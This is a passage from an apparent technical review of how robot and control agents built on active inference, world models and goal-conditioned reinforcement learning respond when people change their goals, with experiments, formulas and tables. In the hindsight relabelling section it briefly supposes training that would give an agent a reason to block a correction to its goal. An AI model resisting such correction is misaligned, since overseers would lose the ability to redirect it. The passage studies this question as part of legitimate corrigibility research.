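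A planner that simulates every option should change its behaviour at once, while a policy network acting alone should not change. An agent that combines them could respond anywhere between these extremes, so the testers should vary both the length of training and the number of search loops. They should also measure how often the agent reaches the new outcome, since it may abandon the old one without finding a replacement. If it fails, they can repeat the test with the habit network switched off. An improvement would show that the habit network had kept the search from finding the new route, while continued failure would suggest that the world model is wrong or the search is still too short.

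Friston and colleagues simulated habit formation and devaluation in *Active Inference and Learning* (2016), but with a small agent that could score all its plans and did not need a habit to narrow its search. The test would be more informative for the larger designs that followed. One of them, in *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines* (2024), controls factory machines with the same kind of tree search and habit network, and its habit network also learns by copying the last action the planner chose. A factory's managers may well want to change the balance between saving energy and keeping up production.

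## A goal image used only in training: contrastive active inference

The agent of Fountas and colleagues still has a planner when someone changes its target, but the agent in *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) acts from its policy network alone. The network learns from futures simulated by a world model, and an image of the desired outcome determines which of those futures are good. The agent doesn't use the image after training.

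A picture is a convenient way to specify a preference, because people only need a snapshot of the desired situation. In their survey of deep active inference, Mazzaglia and colleagues add that few agents had used pictures this way, because images are hard to match.

### Matching a state to a picture

The goal image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, and the target T(o) is a Laplace distribution centred on those pixel values. To use this target directly, an agent has to predict the image its actions would produce and compare it with the goal pixel by pixel. Mazzaglia and colleagues built such an agent as a baseline (the "likelihood" version), and they explain that pixel similarity is a poor guide to how close the agent is to the goal. If the goal is behind a door, an agent standing at the door may be one action away from it, yet its view looks nothing like the goal image.

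The contrastive version doesn't predict images. It learns a matching score for an image o and a latent state s:

f(o, s) = h(o) · g(s)

One network turns the image into a vector h(o), another turns the latent state into a vector g(s), and their dot product is the score. Training raises a state's score with the image the agent saw in that state and lowers its score with other stored images. In the smaller of two grid tasks, each state has 349 such images, 6 from the same sequence and 343 from others.

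To score a simulated state, the agent uses the goal image õ:

G(s) = −f(õ, s) + ln[(1/K) Σ exp f(o_j, s)] − H(Q(a | s))

The first term rewards states that match the goal. The second, a sum over K stored images o_j, penalizes states that also match many other images. The third is an entropy bonus like the one in Millidge's agent, here with a weight of only 0.0003.

For example, suppose two states both match the goal with a score of 4, there are four stored images, and we ignore the entropy bonus. If the first state scores 0 with all four images, its EFE is −4. If the second state scores 4 with one of them and 0 with the rest, its EFE is about −1.3.

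Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the second term to the ambiguity term in the standard EFE. The formula has no separate reward for gaining information, so it gives the agent little reason to explore. The derivation also assumes that future states follow the world model's predictions. The agent can therefore lower its EFE only by acting differently, not by predicting better results from the same actions.

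### Learning from imagined futures

The agent has a policy network and a value network, which Mazzaglia and colleagues call the action network and the expected utility network. After 50 episodes of random actions, training repeats these steps:

1. The agent draws sequences from its stored experience, infers their latent states and updates the world model.
2. From each of these states, the world model simulates a future of 6 or 10 steps, depending on the task, in which the policy network chooses the actions.
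3. The formula for G scores the simulated states. The value network learns to estimate the total EFE still to come, and the policy network learns to choose actions that lower it.
4. After 100 rounds of the first three steps, the policy network controls the agent for one real episode, and the agent stores the new images and actions.

The goal image appears only in the third step. During a real episode, the world model infers the current state from the latest image and its memory, and the policy network turns that state into an action. Deleting the goal image from a trained agent would therefore not change its behaviour.

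### Grids, a robot arm and changing backgrounds

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared the agent with the likelihood version, Dreamer, and a contrastive form of Dreamer. Dreamer is a reinforcement learning method that also trains its policy on imagined futures but learns from rewards. The active inference agents received only the goal image, and the researchers used rewards to measure their success.

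In the grid tasks, the agent had to reach a green tile in an empty room, and the goal image showed the agent on that tile. The likelihood version's average reward was mostly below 0.4 out of a possible 1. The contrastive agent did about as well as the two Dreamer agents on the 6×6 grid. On the 8×8 grid, it reached the goal about twice as consistently as the likelihood version and came close to the Dreamer agents.

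In Reacher, a two-link arm has to put its tip inside a sphere. Mazzaglia and colleagues fixed the sphere's position so that a single image could serve as the goal throughout. The contrastive agent was the fastest to reach stable high rewards with both a large and a small sphere, while the likelihood version failed in every run. With a static background, even a very different pose changes few pixels. The likelihood version gave one such pose a score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 1.00 for the goal itself.

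Another test varied the camera angle and colours and played one of four videos behind the arm, while the goal image kept its original plain blue background. The contrastive agent and contrastive Dreamer still succeeded, but ordinary Dreamer failed. Its reconstructions reproduced details of the background but missed the arm's pose. People may therefore not need a new goal image for this kind of change.

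The contrastive approach also needs less computation. Its matching networks have about 1.3 million parameters, while the network that reconstructs images has 4.5 million and needs 13.8 times as many arithmetic operations. The contrastive agent's total computing time was 0.84 times Dreamer's, and the likelihood version's was 3.24 times Dreamer's.

### Replacing the picture

Mazzaglia and colleagues' training loop shows what changing a trained agent's goal would involve, although they did not try it. Suppose the arm has learned to reach a point on the left, and people now want it to reach one on the right. They would move the arm there, take a picture and replace the old goal image with it.

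The arm keeps going left because the policy network never receives the picture. To change this, people have to repeat the second and third steps of the loop with the new image to retrain the policy and value networks in imagination. They can keep the world model, because its training objective doesn't contain the goal. Unlike with Millidge's agent, there are no rewards to recompute, because the stored experience consists of images and actions.

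The simulated futures start from states throughout the stored experience, whereas the tree search of Fountas and colleagues starts from the agent's current state. If even a few stored states are near the new goal, the policy network can learn to reach it from those states, and the value network can pass that information back to more distant states.

The matching score may also help, because it depends on how common an image is in the stored experience. If half the stored images show the old goal, a perfectly trained score gives that goal an EFE of about −ln 2, or −0.7. If only 1% show the new goal, its EFE is about −ln 100, or −4.6. A rarely seen goal therefore gives a stronger signal, as long as the agent has seen it often enough to recognize it.

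The value network can reflect the old goal for a while after the goal changes because, like Millidge's, it learns partly from its own estimates. With the published settings and ten-step futures, those estimates have a total weight of about 0.92 in its training target for the first state. If the old goal makes them all wrong by 10 points, the target will be wrong by about 9.2. Repeated updates shrink the error, but starting both networks from scratch removes it at once.

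Even then, the stored experience still reflects the old goal, and the new goal image may be ambiguous. The grid agent sees only nearby tiles, so two corners of an empty room may look the same.

### What retraining costs

*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) measured how long it takes to extract a policy from a trained world model. The model had 48 million parameters and covered 80 simulated control and robot-arm tasks. Training a policy for one task took 10,000 gradient steps, or 9.3 minutes on a single graphics card, with no new data from the environment. The policies earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2, a method that plans as it acts, even though both used the same data and nearly the same world model.

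Those 9.3 minutes cover only the last stage. Before that, the world model had learned to predict each task's reward from recordings of agents learning the task, with 40,000 to 120,000 attempts per task. People would first have to teach the model a new reward for any goal outside the 80 tasks. A goal image avoids that step, but only if the matching score works for the new image.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that one policy for many tasks performed poorly, so they trained a separate one for each task. Each further correction would then require another round of training. (A policy that receives the goal as an input can avoid this.)

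*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the goal image with a video or a written instruction. Pretrained networks convert it into a short sequence of target latent states, and a policy trains in imagination to match that sequence, without rewards. On 14 tasks that the stored data covered, policies trained from written instructions averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Scores ranged from 0.35 for making a stick figure run to about 1 for several easier tasks. Each new instruction requires training a new policy, but not collecting new data.

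*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) also improves a policy purely inside a world model, after learning to predict the rewards for several tasks from recorded data. It notes that the earlier training objectives may have to continue during this stage to preserve what the model has learned. We therefore can't assume that retraining the policy in such a design will leave the world model intact.

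### When imagined practice fails

Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. Their grid agent's matching score was high in all four corners of the room, although the green corner and the tiles around it stood out most. If the agent had never visited the green corner, it might have learned to stop in another one. This would look like a reasonable solution in imagination, so people have to test the retrained agent in the real environment.

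Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tested a correction in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. They trained agents to reach the centre of one of four rooms, then moved the goal to the opposite room. In a box-pushing puzzle, they changed the boxes' destinations. The agents had to learn the new tasks entirely in imagination.

DreamerV3 agents received new policy and value networks and a new reward predictor trained on stored experience with relabelled rewards. With the rest of the world model frozen, they failed on all five tasks. Unfreezing it helped on only one task, the smallest grid. On two of the five tasks, DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original goal either, so those failures are weak evidence about correction.

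Tamassia and colleagues' model predicts the agent's position, or the positions of the boxes, and calculates the reward from that prediction alone. People can therefore write a new reward rule without training a reward predictor. When the original training included full position labels, new policies adapted almost immediately on all five tasks.

They argue that ordinary world models adapt badly partly because the original task's rewards shape their latent states. The contrastive agent avoids this problem because neither rewards nor the goal image enter its world model's training objective. But its matching score still has to be accurate for the new picture, much as the other agents have to recognize the new goal from their latent states.

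In the same experiments, retraining had an advantage over planning. Tree search with the new goal and no further training succeeded in 75.6% of test episodes. It never reached the goal from the most distant starting point in the larger three-dimensional environment, whereas a policy retrained in imagination could learn that task. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, the same search still succeeded in only 79.3% of episodes overall, so most of its failures came from the limited search rather than from model errors.

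Broad exploration before the correction can help. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents explore without a task, then trained new policies inside the world models learned from that exploration. In simulated body control, many of these policies performed as well as agents trained directly on the task. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the best policy reached only 51% of the directly trained agents' performance before practising the task in the real game.

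The effect of more training in imagination depended on the task. For a simulated walker, increasing it from 5,000 to 500,000 updates improved both the initial policy and its later learning from real experience. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave a better initial policy than 5,000, but the agent then learned less from real experience. With 500,000 updates, the initial policy improved no further and later learning suffered much more. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicts familiar states well but not the steps needed for further progress, so longer training makes the policy more committed to what the model already predicts well.

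Some models aren't accurate enough for this kind of training. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which uses world models to help adapt robot policies, describes one as "not accurate enough to optimize a policy inside it".

A low prediction error does not guarantee that a model will lead to good actions either. Georgiev and colleagues trained two models to predict how far a ball would travel when thrown towards a wall, then used each to search for the best angle. The less accurate model led to a much better throw, because its predictions changed smoothly with the angle and the optimizer did not get stuck. Before a correction, people should therefore check how well policies trained in the model perform in reality, as well as how accurate the model's predictions are.

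### A factory agent that keeps adjusting its policy

The contrastive agent imagines at most ten steps and relies on its value network beyond that. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) describes an agent designed to look much further ahead. It switches six parallel factory machines on and off to save energy without losing much production. The effect of its choices becomes clear only over about eight hours, in which it can take thousands of actions.

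The agent's world model predicts 300 steps ahead in a single jump. Since the outcome depends on what the agent does in the meantime, the model also receives the policy network's input, first hidden layer and output as a description of the policy. Training computes the EFE of the predicted outcome, backpropagates its gradient through the world model to the policy network, and adjusts the policy network's weights to lower the EFE. The agent needs no tree search or value network.

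The preference enters through a function Ψ, which turns the predicted observation into a score between 0 and 1. The preference term of the EFE is −ln Ψ. The score combines production and energy use over the past eight hours:

R = production × σ(c × energy saving)

Production is a fraction of the maximum rate, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is the weight on energy savings. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues describe this score as analogous to a reward.

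The preference also affects the world model. Each observation includes the production score, the energy score and the combined score, along with the state of the machines and the queue of parts. Errors in predicting the three scores get four sevenths of the weight in the model's reconstruction loss. The contrastive agent's world model has no comparable link to the agent's goal.

In ten simulated runs of a month each, the agent improved energy efficiency per part by 10.21% compared with leaving all machines on. The table compares it with DQN agents from an earlier study, whose rewards put different weights on production:

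| Agent | Production lost | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, production weight 0.93 | 4.82% | 10.87% |
| DQN, production weight 0.94 | 3.34% | 9.92% |
| Active inference agent | 2.59% | 12.49% |
| DQN, production weight 0.95 | 1.27% | 7.00% |
| DQN, production weight 0.99 | 0.40% | 2.46% |

The active inference agent beat the first two DQN agents on both measures. The other two DQN agents lost less production but saved much less energy, so the choice between them and the active inference agent depends on whether the factory's managers care more about production or energy.

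If the managers change their minds, this agent has an advantage over the contrastive one because it still makes one gradient update to its policy every 300 steps after training, using the EFE. A new Ψ would start to affect the policy at the next update, though a single update might change little. Running many updates on stored observations before restarting the machines would be safer than letting the policy adjust while they run.

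How much else has to change depends on the correction. To change the balance between production and energy, people could recompute the stored combined scores from the two separate ones and retrain the world model to predict the results. Or they could write Ψ in terms of the separate scores, which the model already predicts. But to make the agent reduce wear on the machines, they would first have to add a measure of wear to its observations and collect new data.

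## Robots in which a learned policy proposes and a target selects

The contrastive agent has to retrain when its goal changes because it uses its goal image only in training. Two robots from Shingo Murata's laboratory at Keio University use the goal image at every decision. A learned model proposes a limited number of candidate actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest EFE. *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* (Murata, 2026) presents both robots as examples of this approach.

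People can replace the goal image without retraining, and the new image immediately changes how the robot ranks its candidate actions. But the candidates come from human demonstrations, so the robot may have no action that reaches the new goal.

### A robot arm with 64 movements

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) describes a robot arm at a table with a dish, a pan, a pot with a lid, and one or two coloured balls. People steered the arm through eight kinds of movement, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. They recorded the movements in pairs, with five demonstrations of each valid pair. Each movement takes about 50 time steps, or ten seconds.

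An action model learns to compress 50 steps of joint angles into a vector. It approximates this vector as the sum of two others, one from each of two learned lists of eight. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 possible "abstract actions", and a decoder can turn each back into joint angles.

Simulating all 64 step by step takes 71.8 milliseconds. Fujii and Murata therefore trained another network, the abstract world model, to predict the state at the end of the movement directly from the current state and an abstract action. This reduces the time to 2.37 milliseconds. The main world model then predicts the camera image for that final state.

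The target is a Gaussian centred on the goal image o*, so the score is:

G = γ E[‖o − o*‖²] − information gain

Here o is the predicted image, and a higher precision γ means a narrower Gaussian. Comparing pixels worked badly for the likelihood version of the contrastive agent. It probably works better here because the arm compares images only after a complete movement, when the ball has either arrived or not.

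The arm succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, 140 with balls and 24 with the lid. A diffusion policy that took the goal image as input and acted without scoring alternatives succeeded in 24.4%. Without the abstract world model, the arm's success rate fell to 37.2%. Most of the full system's failures came from wrong predictions. For example, the arm sometimes chose a movement that grasped nothing because the model predicted the ball would reach its destination anyway.

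Fujii and Murata did not repeat these trials without the information term, but they varied γ in a separate test. The blue ball was in the pan and the lid was closed, so the robot could not see whether the pot contained a red ball. They compared two actions:

| Precision γ | EFE of moving the blue ball to the dish (the goal) | EFE of opening the lid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

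The robot pursued the goal at the high precision and opened the lid to look into the pot at the low one. Based on these scores, opening the lid gains about 1.5 more units of information but leaves the squared image difference about 1,030 higher. The choice therefore changes at a precision γ of about 0.0015. A new goal image changes this threshold, so people may have to retune γ, as with the Mountain Car agent's ρ.

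### A mobile robot that proposes routes

In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2025), a robot drives around a room of about 4.7 by 6.3 metres. Similar black chairs line three of the walls, so the robot often can't determine its location from a single image. Its training data come from 100 minutes of remote-controlled driving.

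A diffusion policy proposes the routes. It learns to remove noise added to recorded action sequences, and it produces a new sequence by starting from random noise and denoising it in ten steps. It receives the two latest camera images but not the goal. At each decision it proposes eight sequences of 64 actions, and the robot carries out the first 32 actions of the best one.

The world model has a fast part for immediate changes and a slow part that keeps track of the layout of the room. For each sequence, it predicts the images the robot would see. The score combines the expected information gain with the distance between these images and the goal image. Yokozawa and colleagues measure that distance using learned features, which they trained so that the distance between two images' features reflects how far apart in the room the robot took them.

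The weight on the goal distance increases with the number of decisions n:

w = 0.08 + 2.92 / (1 + exp(−0.6(n − 10)))

It is about 0.09 at the start, 1.5 after ten decisions and 3 after twenty, so the robot explores first and concentrates on the goal later.

Each main version ran 36 trials, half of them from positions where the robot had to explore to find out where it was:

| Version | All trials | Exploration needed | Exploration not needed |
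|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the information term | 53% | 28% | 78% |
| World model with a single timescale | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Gaussian proposals instead of the diffusion policy | 36% | 44% | 28% |

The information term made a large difference where the robot needed to explore. In the other trials, removing it led to one more success in 18, which could easily be chance. Two existing navigation policies, FlowNav and NoMaD, succeeded in 50% and 8% of trials.

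### Changing the goal after training

Each robot used the same trained networks to pursue different goals. Fujii and Murata's goals included moving either ball and opening or closing the lid. Yokozawa and colleagues state that people can specify new goal images after training and keep the same policy and world model. With random starting points and goals in the same room, their robot succeeded in 25 of 36 trials. When they added unfamiliar obstacles, it succeeded in 6 of 16.

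This is direct evidence that a new target can take effect without retraining, at least within the room and movements the demonstrations covered. Neither paper reports changing the goal during a trial.

The arm scores its 64 candidates in a few milliseconds, whereas the mobile robot needs about five seconds per decision on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

The changing weight on the mobile robot's target could also hide a correction at first. If people replace the goal image and restart the count of decisions, the target has little influence for about the first minute of driving. Someone who watched only that minute might think the robot had ignored the new goal.

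The arm looks only one movement ahead, so it may reject a first step that leads away from the goal, as the Mountain Car agent may. For example, to put a ball into a closed pot, the arm has to open the lid, which makes the scene look less like a goal image in which the lid is closed. Fujii and Murata leave tasks that require several movements to future work.

### An action that nobody demonstrated

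Yokozawa and colleagues relate the policy and the target through this formula:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(−G(π))

P₀(π) is the probability of plan π before scoring, and here the diffusion policy supplies it. A new target changes the score G but not P₀. If P₀ is zero for a plan, the robot will never choose that plan, however good its score.

For example, suppose the mobile robot is in a gap too narrow to turn around in, and the demonstrators only drove forwards. The goal was two metres ahead of the robot, and people move it to one metre behind. For simplicity, the EFE is the square of the distance to the goal in metres, with no information term.

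| Action | EFE, old target | EFE, new target | Chance that a proposal is this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive two metres ahead | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| Drive one metre ahead | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| Stay | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Back up one metre | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The new target reverses the ranking immediately. Under the old target, the two-metre drive is almost certainly among the eight proposals, and the robot chooses it. Under the new target, the robot should back up, but the policy never proposes this. The eight proposals include "stay" 57% of the time, and then the robot stays where it is. Otherwise it nearly always drives one metre ahead, away from the new goal.

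*World Action Planner* (2026) treats this kind of loss separately in its mathematical analysis. It uses the errors of the world model and of the ranking to bound how much worse the chosen action can be than the best candidate, then adds an error for searching only a finite number of candidates. When the robot in the example stays where it is, it has chosen the best candidate available, so a better world model or ranking would not help.

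More proposals help only if the policy sometimes suggests the right action. If each proposal had a 1% chance of being to back up, a set of eight would include that action 8% of the time, and a set of 300 would include it 95% of the time. But if computing time grows in proportion to the number of proposals, the robot would need about three minutes per decision to consider 300.

The tree-search agent of Fountas and colleagues can still choose among a few simple actions without its habit network. The mobile robot depends more on its policy, because most random 64-step sequences are useless. Replacing the learned policy's proposals with Gaussian ones halved the robot's success rate. The cross-entropy method, which builds plans from scratch, failed in all nine of its trials, even though none required exploration.

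The arm scores all 64 abstract actions every time, so it cannot miss one by chance, but more computation cannot add actions to the list. To add a new one, people would have to demonstrate the movement and retrain the action model, the abstract world model, and probably the main world model.

An action on the list can also fail if nobody demonstrated it in a similar scene. In one test, the table held only a blue ball, and the abstract world model had to predict the result of moving a ball from the empty pot to the pan. It predicted an image with red balls on both the dish and the pan. A correction based on such a prediction could make the arm choose a movement that accomplishes nothing.

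### Going beyond the demonstrated actions

Researchers outside active inference combine policies and world models in a similar way. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems that leave a trained policy unchanged and use a world model to choose among its proposals. One of these systems, from *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025), has one version that picks the proposal with the highest predicted reward and another that uses the world model to optimize the actions directly.

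In the narrow gap, direct optimization could turn "stay" into "back up", because each small movement backwards improves the score. The optimization works only if the world model can predict what happens when the robot reverses. In the same paper, a world model trained only on expert demonstrations had limited predictive ability, so the world model's training data need to include more than the actions people want the policy to copy.

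Li, Jafari and Matta (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, collected such data for a simulated robot that pushes a ball uphill around an obstacle. Jafari and Matta also worked on the factory agent. The paper proposes a design in which one trained model both suggests actions and predicts the results of actions it is given. Besides successful demonstrations, the team recorded 65,195 short experiments in which they restarted the simulator from a recorded state and tried a different action. The model learned to predict unsafe results as well as safe ones, but it learned to suggest actions only from successful demonstrations and safe variations on them.

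Li and colleagues note that "even perfect scoring cannot select an action that was never proposed." They also tested separate proposal models with an exact simulator in place of a learned world model. With about 50 milliseconds per decision, one learned model succeeded in 16 of 18 trials in the original scenes and in all 18 trials with new starting points and goals. With about the same computing time, the cross-entropy method failed every trial, although a much longer search closed most of the gap.

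A learned policy can therefore propose useful actions for a new goal when the task is similar. Its proposals also depend on the goal, unlike the mobile robot's. But Li and colleagues have not yet tested the complete design, in which the learned model supplies both the proposals and the predictions, and EFE chooses the action.

### Predictions that lose the obstacle

A correction to the target can also fail when the planner isn't limited to a learned policy's proposals. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a simulated car that searches for actions with a form of the cross-entropy method, testing 500 sequences in each of five rounds. The researchers first fitted its target, a distribution over latent states, to expert driving without obstacles, but it gave a higher probability to states with an obstacle ahead than to clear ones. After they changed the target to penalize obstacle states,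 it ranked the states inferred from real images correctly, but the car still didn't avoid any obstacles.

The main cause seems to be the world model. The researchers trained a small network to detect obstacles from the latent state. Given one state with an obstacle and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time when the states came from real images, and 71% of the time after 15 simulated steps. Some of the drop may have occurred because the detector had never trained on simulated states.

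The agent also had no sign that anything was missing, because its information term, the disagreement among its ensemble of networks, distinguished obstacle scenes from clear ones no better than chance. With the same world model, the car avoided all 28 obstacles when it was given their coordinates and hand-written rules for avoiding them. The experiments used only one trained model, but they show why people should check that a robot's predictions include whatever the new target refers to.

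## Policies that take the goal as an input: goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

The two robots from Murata's laboratory follow a new goal image immediately because they score their candidate actions against it at every decision. The policy that proposes those actions never receives the image. A goal-conditioned policy instead takes the goal and the current state as inputs and outputs an action directly, so people correct it by changing the goal they give it.

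In the two-action example from the beginning, such a network would train with both goals and learn to choose A nine times out of ten when the input is A, and B equally often when the input is B. Swapping the input would then reverse its behaviour as quickly as swapping the target reverses the planner's, and the network would not have to simulate the future. But it can respond correctly only to the kinds of goals its training prepared it for, and a single goal leaves out much of what a target distribution can express.

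### One network for many goals

In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value functions, which use one network to estimate the value of an action for many goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a setup in which each goal g has its own reward function and every training episode begins with a random state and goal. The network estimates Q(s, a, g), the total reward for goal g that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Because all goals share the same weights, the network can make reasonable estimates for combinations of state and goal that did not appear in training.

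An untrained agent rarely reaches its assigned goal, so it has few successes to learn from. Hindsight relabelling creates more. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the method replaces the goal of a recorded episode with one the agent achieved, typically the final state. For example, if a robot arm is supposed to push a puck to the left edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, changing the goal to "middle" turns the recording into an example of success.

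After a correction to Millidge's agent, people would have to recompute its stored rewards and retrain it. Hindsight relabelling does much of this recomputing and retraining in advance, for many goals at once. It can also prepare a policy for goals that nobody gave the agent, as long as the agent reached them by accident.

In this setup the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so the agent never experiences a correction during training. If the goal is later changed partway through an episode, a policy without memory should head towards the new goal from wherever it is. Training also gives it no reason to prevent the change. Training could give it one if some episodes included corrections but still rewarded the agent for reaching the original goal, because blocking the correction would then increase its reward.

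### The optimal policy for every goal

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* applies the same idea to active inference. Its Proposition 7 concerns a policy that receives the current latent state z and the goal's latent state z_g. For one state and one goal, the training loss is:

L = Σ π(a | z, z_g) G(a, z, z_g) − (1/ζ) H(π)

The sum runs over actions, or over whole plans if the agent looks further ahead. G is the EFE when the target is centred on z_g, H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and ζ is the precision. To find the best policy, first write down the softmax that a planner would use:

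π*(a | z, z_g) = exp(−ζ G(a, z, z_g)) / Z

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives G = −(1/ζ)(ln π* + ln Z). Substituting this into the loss, and writing the entropy as −Σ π ln π, gives:

L = (1/ζ) Σ π (ln π − ln π*) − (1/ζ) ln Z = (1/ζ) KL(π ‖ π*) − (1/ζ) ln Z

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest when the policy equals the softmax of negative EFE. Millidge's policy network approaches a softmax of this kind for one fixed preference, while this network has to learn one for every goal.

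The result is purely theoretical, and the paper leaves open how closely a network of practical size can approach the optimum.

Training averages the loss over the goals it draws, so goals that never occur in training contribute nothing to the loss. In the two-action example, a network trained only with A as its goal could reach the lowest possible training loss and still choose A nine times out of ten when given B as its goal.

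### What stays in the weights

Only the location of the goal is an input to this policy. The width of the target, its Gaussian form, the precision and the weight on exploration are part of the training loss, so they end up in the network's weights.

Suppose a direct route ends exactly at the goal but teaches the agent nothing. A detour ends one unit away and provides one unit of information. At a precision of 1, the width of the target decides which route is better:

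| Width of the target | EFE of the direct route | EFE of the detour | Probability of the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 − 1 = −0.875 | 29% |

A planner would change its choice as soon as someone edited the width. A policy trained with a width of 0.5 would still prefer the direct route, and would do the same in similar situations whatever its goal. Making it explore more would require retraining.

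Another solution is to make more of the target an input. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, trained policies that receive the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian over goal states. The reward for reaching state s is the log probability of that state, without the constant terms:

r = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This is the preference term of the EFE with its sign reversed. A small variance makes a property of the state important, while a large one lets the agent ignore it. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to put a red object into a box and could leave three other objects anywhere. A single goal state would have had to specify positions for all four objects. The covariance can also express a relation, such as keeping an object near a box wherever the box is.

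For hindsight relabelling, Nasiriany and colleagues replace the mean with a state the agent reached and pick a covariance at random from those already stored. The method can fit the mean and covariance to 30 to 50 examples of success, so people don't need to set them by hand. In tests on single tasks, policies trained this way often did as well as policies trained on the true reward.

On longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box, the policy received a separate goal distribution for each block. It learned much faster than a policy that received only the final arrangement as its goal. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because only it had examples of each completed subtask. But the evaluation used new goal distributions, so its policy could follow targets it had not trained on.

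Any reward for reaching states can be converted into a target distribution, as in Millidge's derivation, so a target distribution given as input could in principle express almost any correction. In practice, a network's input must be a limited set of numbers, and the chosen type of distribution restricts what those numbers can describe.

A policy can also take the weights on competing aims as an input. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) starts with a reward made of several components, such as progress and control cost. The agent collects experience under its usual reward. In about half of the training updates, the program multiplies the weights by random factors between 0.25 and 4, recomputes the stored rewards, and gives the policy the altered weights.

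The variety improved performance on the usual reward by around 10% across 23 control tasks. It also let the researchers adjust the trained policy to related goals without retraining. The policy was easier to adjust if the agent had explored under varied rewards, but it then performed worse on the original task. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports a smaller test on CartPole, in which changing a single number shifted a trained policy between balancing the pole for longer and switching direction less often.

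With an input like this, the managers of the simulated factory could change the balance between production and energy use without retraining the agent. But Nauman and colleagues' random factors are never negative, so the policy can learn to give less weight to something it was rewarded for, but it is never trained to avoid that thing.

### Goals in another room

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a goal input works compared with planning. On 23 datasets of recorded movement without rewards, it compared PLDM, the JEPA planner that *LeWorldModel* later used as a point of comparison, with five methods that act directly from a policy. All results are averages over three training runs.

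In the main environment, a dot moves around two rooms connected by a door. The agent sees the rooms from above in a 64 by 64 pixel image. It has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a random goal in the other room. Most datasets contain about 3 million steps. In the standard one, around 35% of the recorded trajectories pass through the door. The researchers then created a version of the same size in which no trajectory passes through the door.

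| Method | How it chooses actions | Success with standard data | Success without door crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning | Copies actions that led to the goal in the data | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | Learns which goals are reachable from each state | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning | Learns a value for each action and goal | 93.6% | 22.0% |
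| HIQL | One policy sets subgoals, another reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | Moves in a chosen direction through a learned space | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | Plans with a learned world model | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, the planner performed worse than the other methods. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a world model benefits less from well-chosen trajectories because it learns only how the environment responds, while the other methods also learn how to act.

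Without door crossings in the data, all the methods except HILP lost most of their success. The first four learn from pairs of states and goals taken from the same trajectory, so they never train on a pair that spans both rooms, even though both rooms appear throughout the data. The planner did somewhat better, but its lead over HIQL was small compared with the variation between runs.

This matters for corrections because the policy can fail to reach a new goal, even a familiar place, if training didn't pair that goal with states like the current one. The same problem appeared when the recorded trajectories were too short to cross the rooms, or so random that they stayed near their starting points. In both cases, HILP and the planner did better than the four goal-conditioned methods. The planner also needed the least data, reaching almost 50% success with only a few thousand steps.

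In the second environment, the agent had to push a ball-like point through small mazes, each on a four-by-four grid. On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. The researchers then trained agents on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and tested them on 40 new ones, with the start and the goal at least three cells apart. The planner did best on the new mazes, even after training on only five. The other methods, including HILP, did worse as the layouts became less like the training mazes.

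Changing an agent's preferences is different from putting it in a new maze, but the two often happen together, since a correction may send the agent somewhere it has rarely been. The planner's flexibility requires much more computing time, though, at 13.44 seconds per 200-step episode compared with 0.12 seconds for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning. Sobal and colleagues also caution that their environments are simple, so the ranking may be different on physical robots.

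### From reaching a goal to avoiding it

Sobal and colleagues also tried a more drastic correction, turning the goal into something to avoid. They used the planner and HILP as trained on the standard data, without further training. A second dot chased the agent along the shortest path. At every step, the agent received the chaser's position in place of the goal, and it succeeded if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps.

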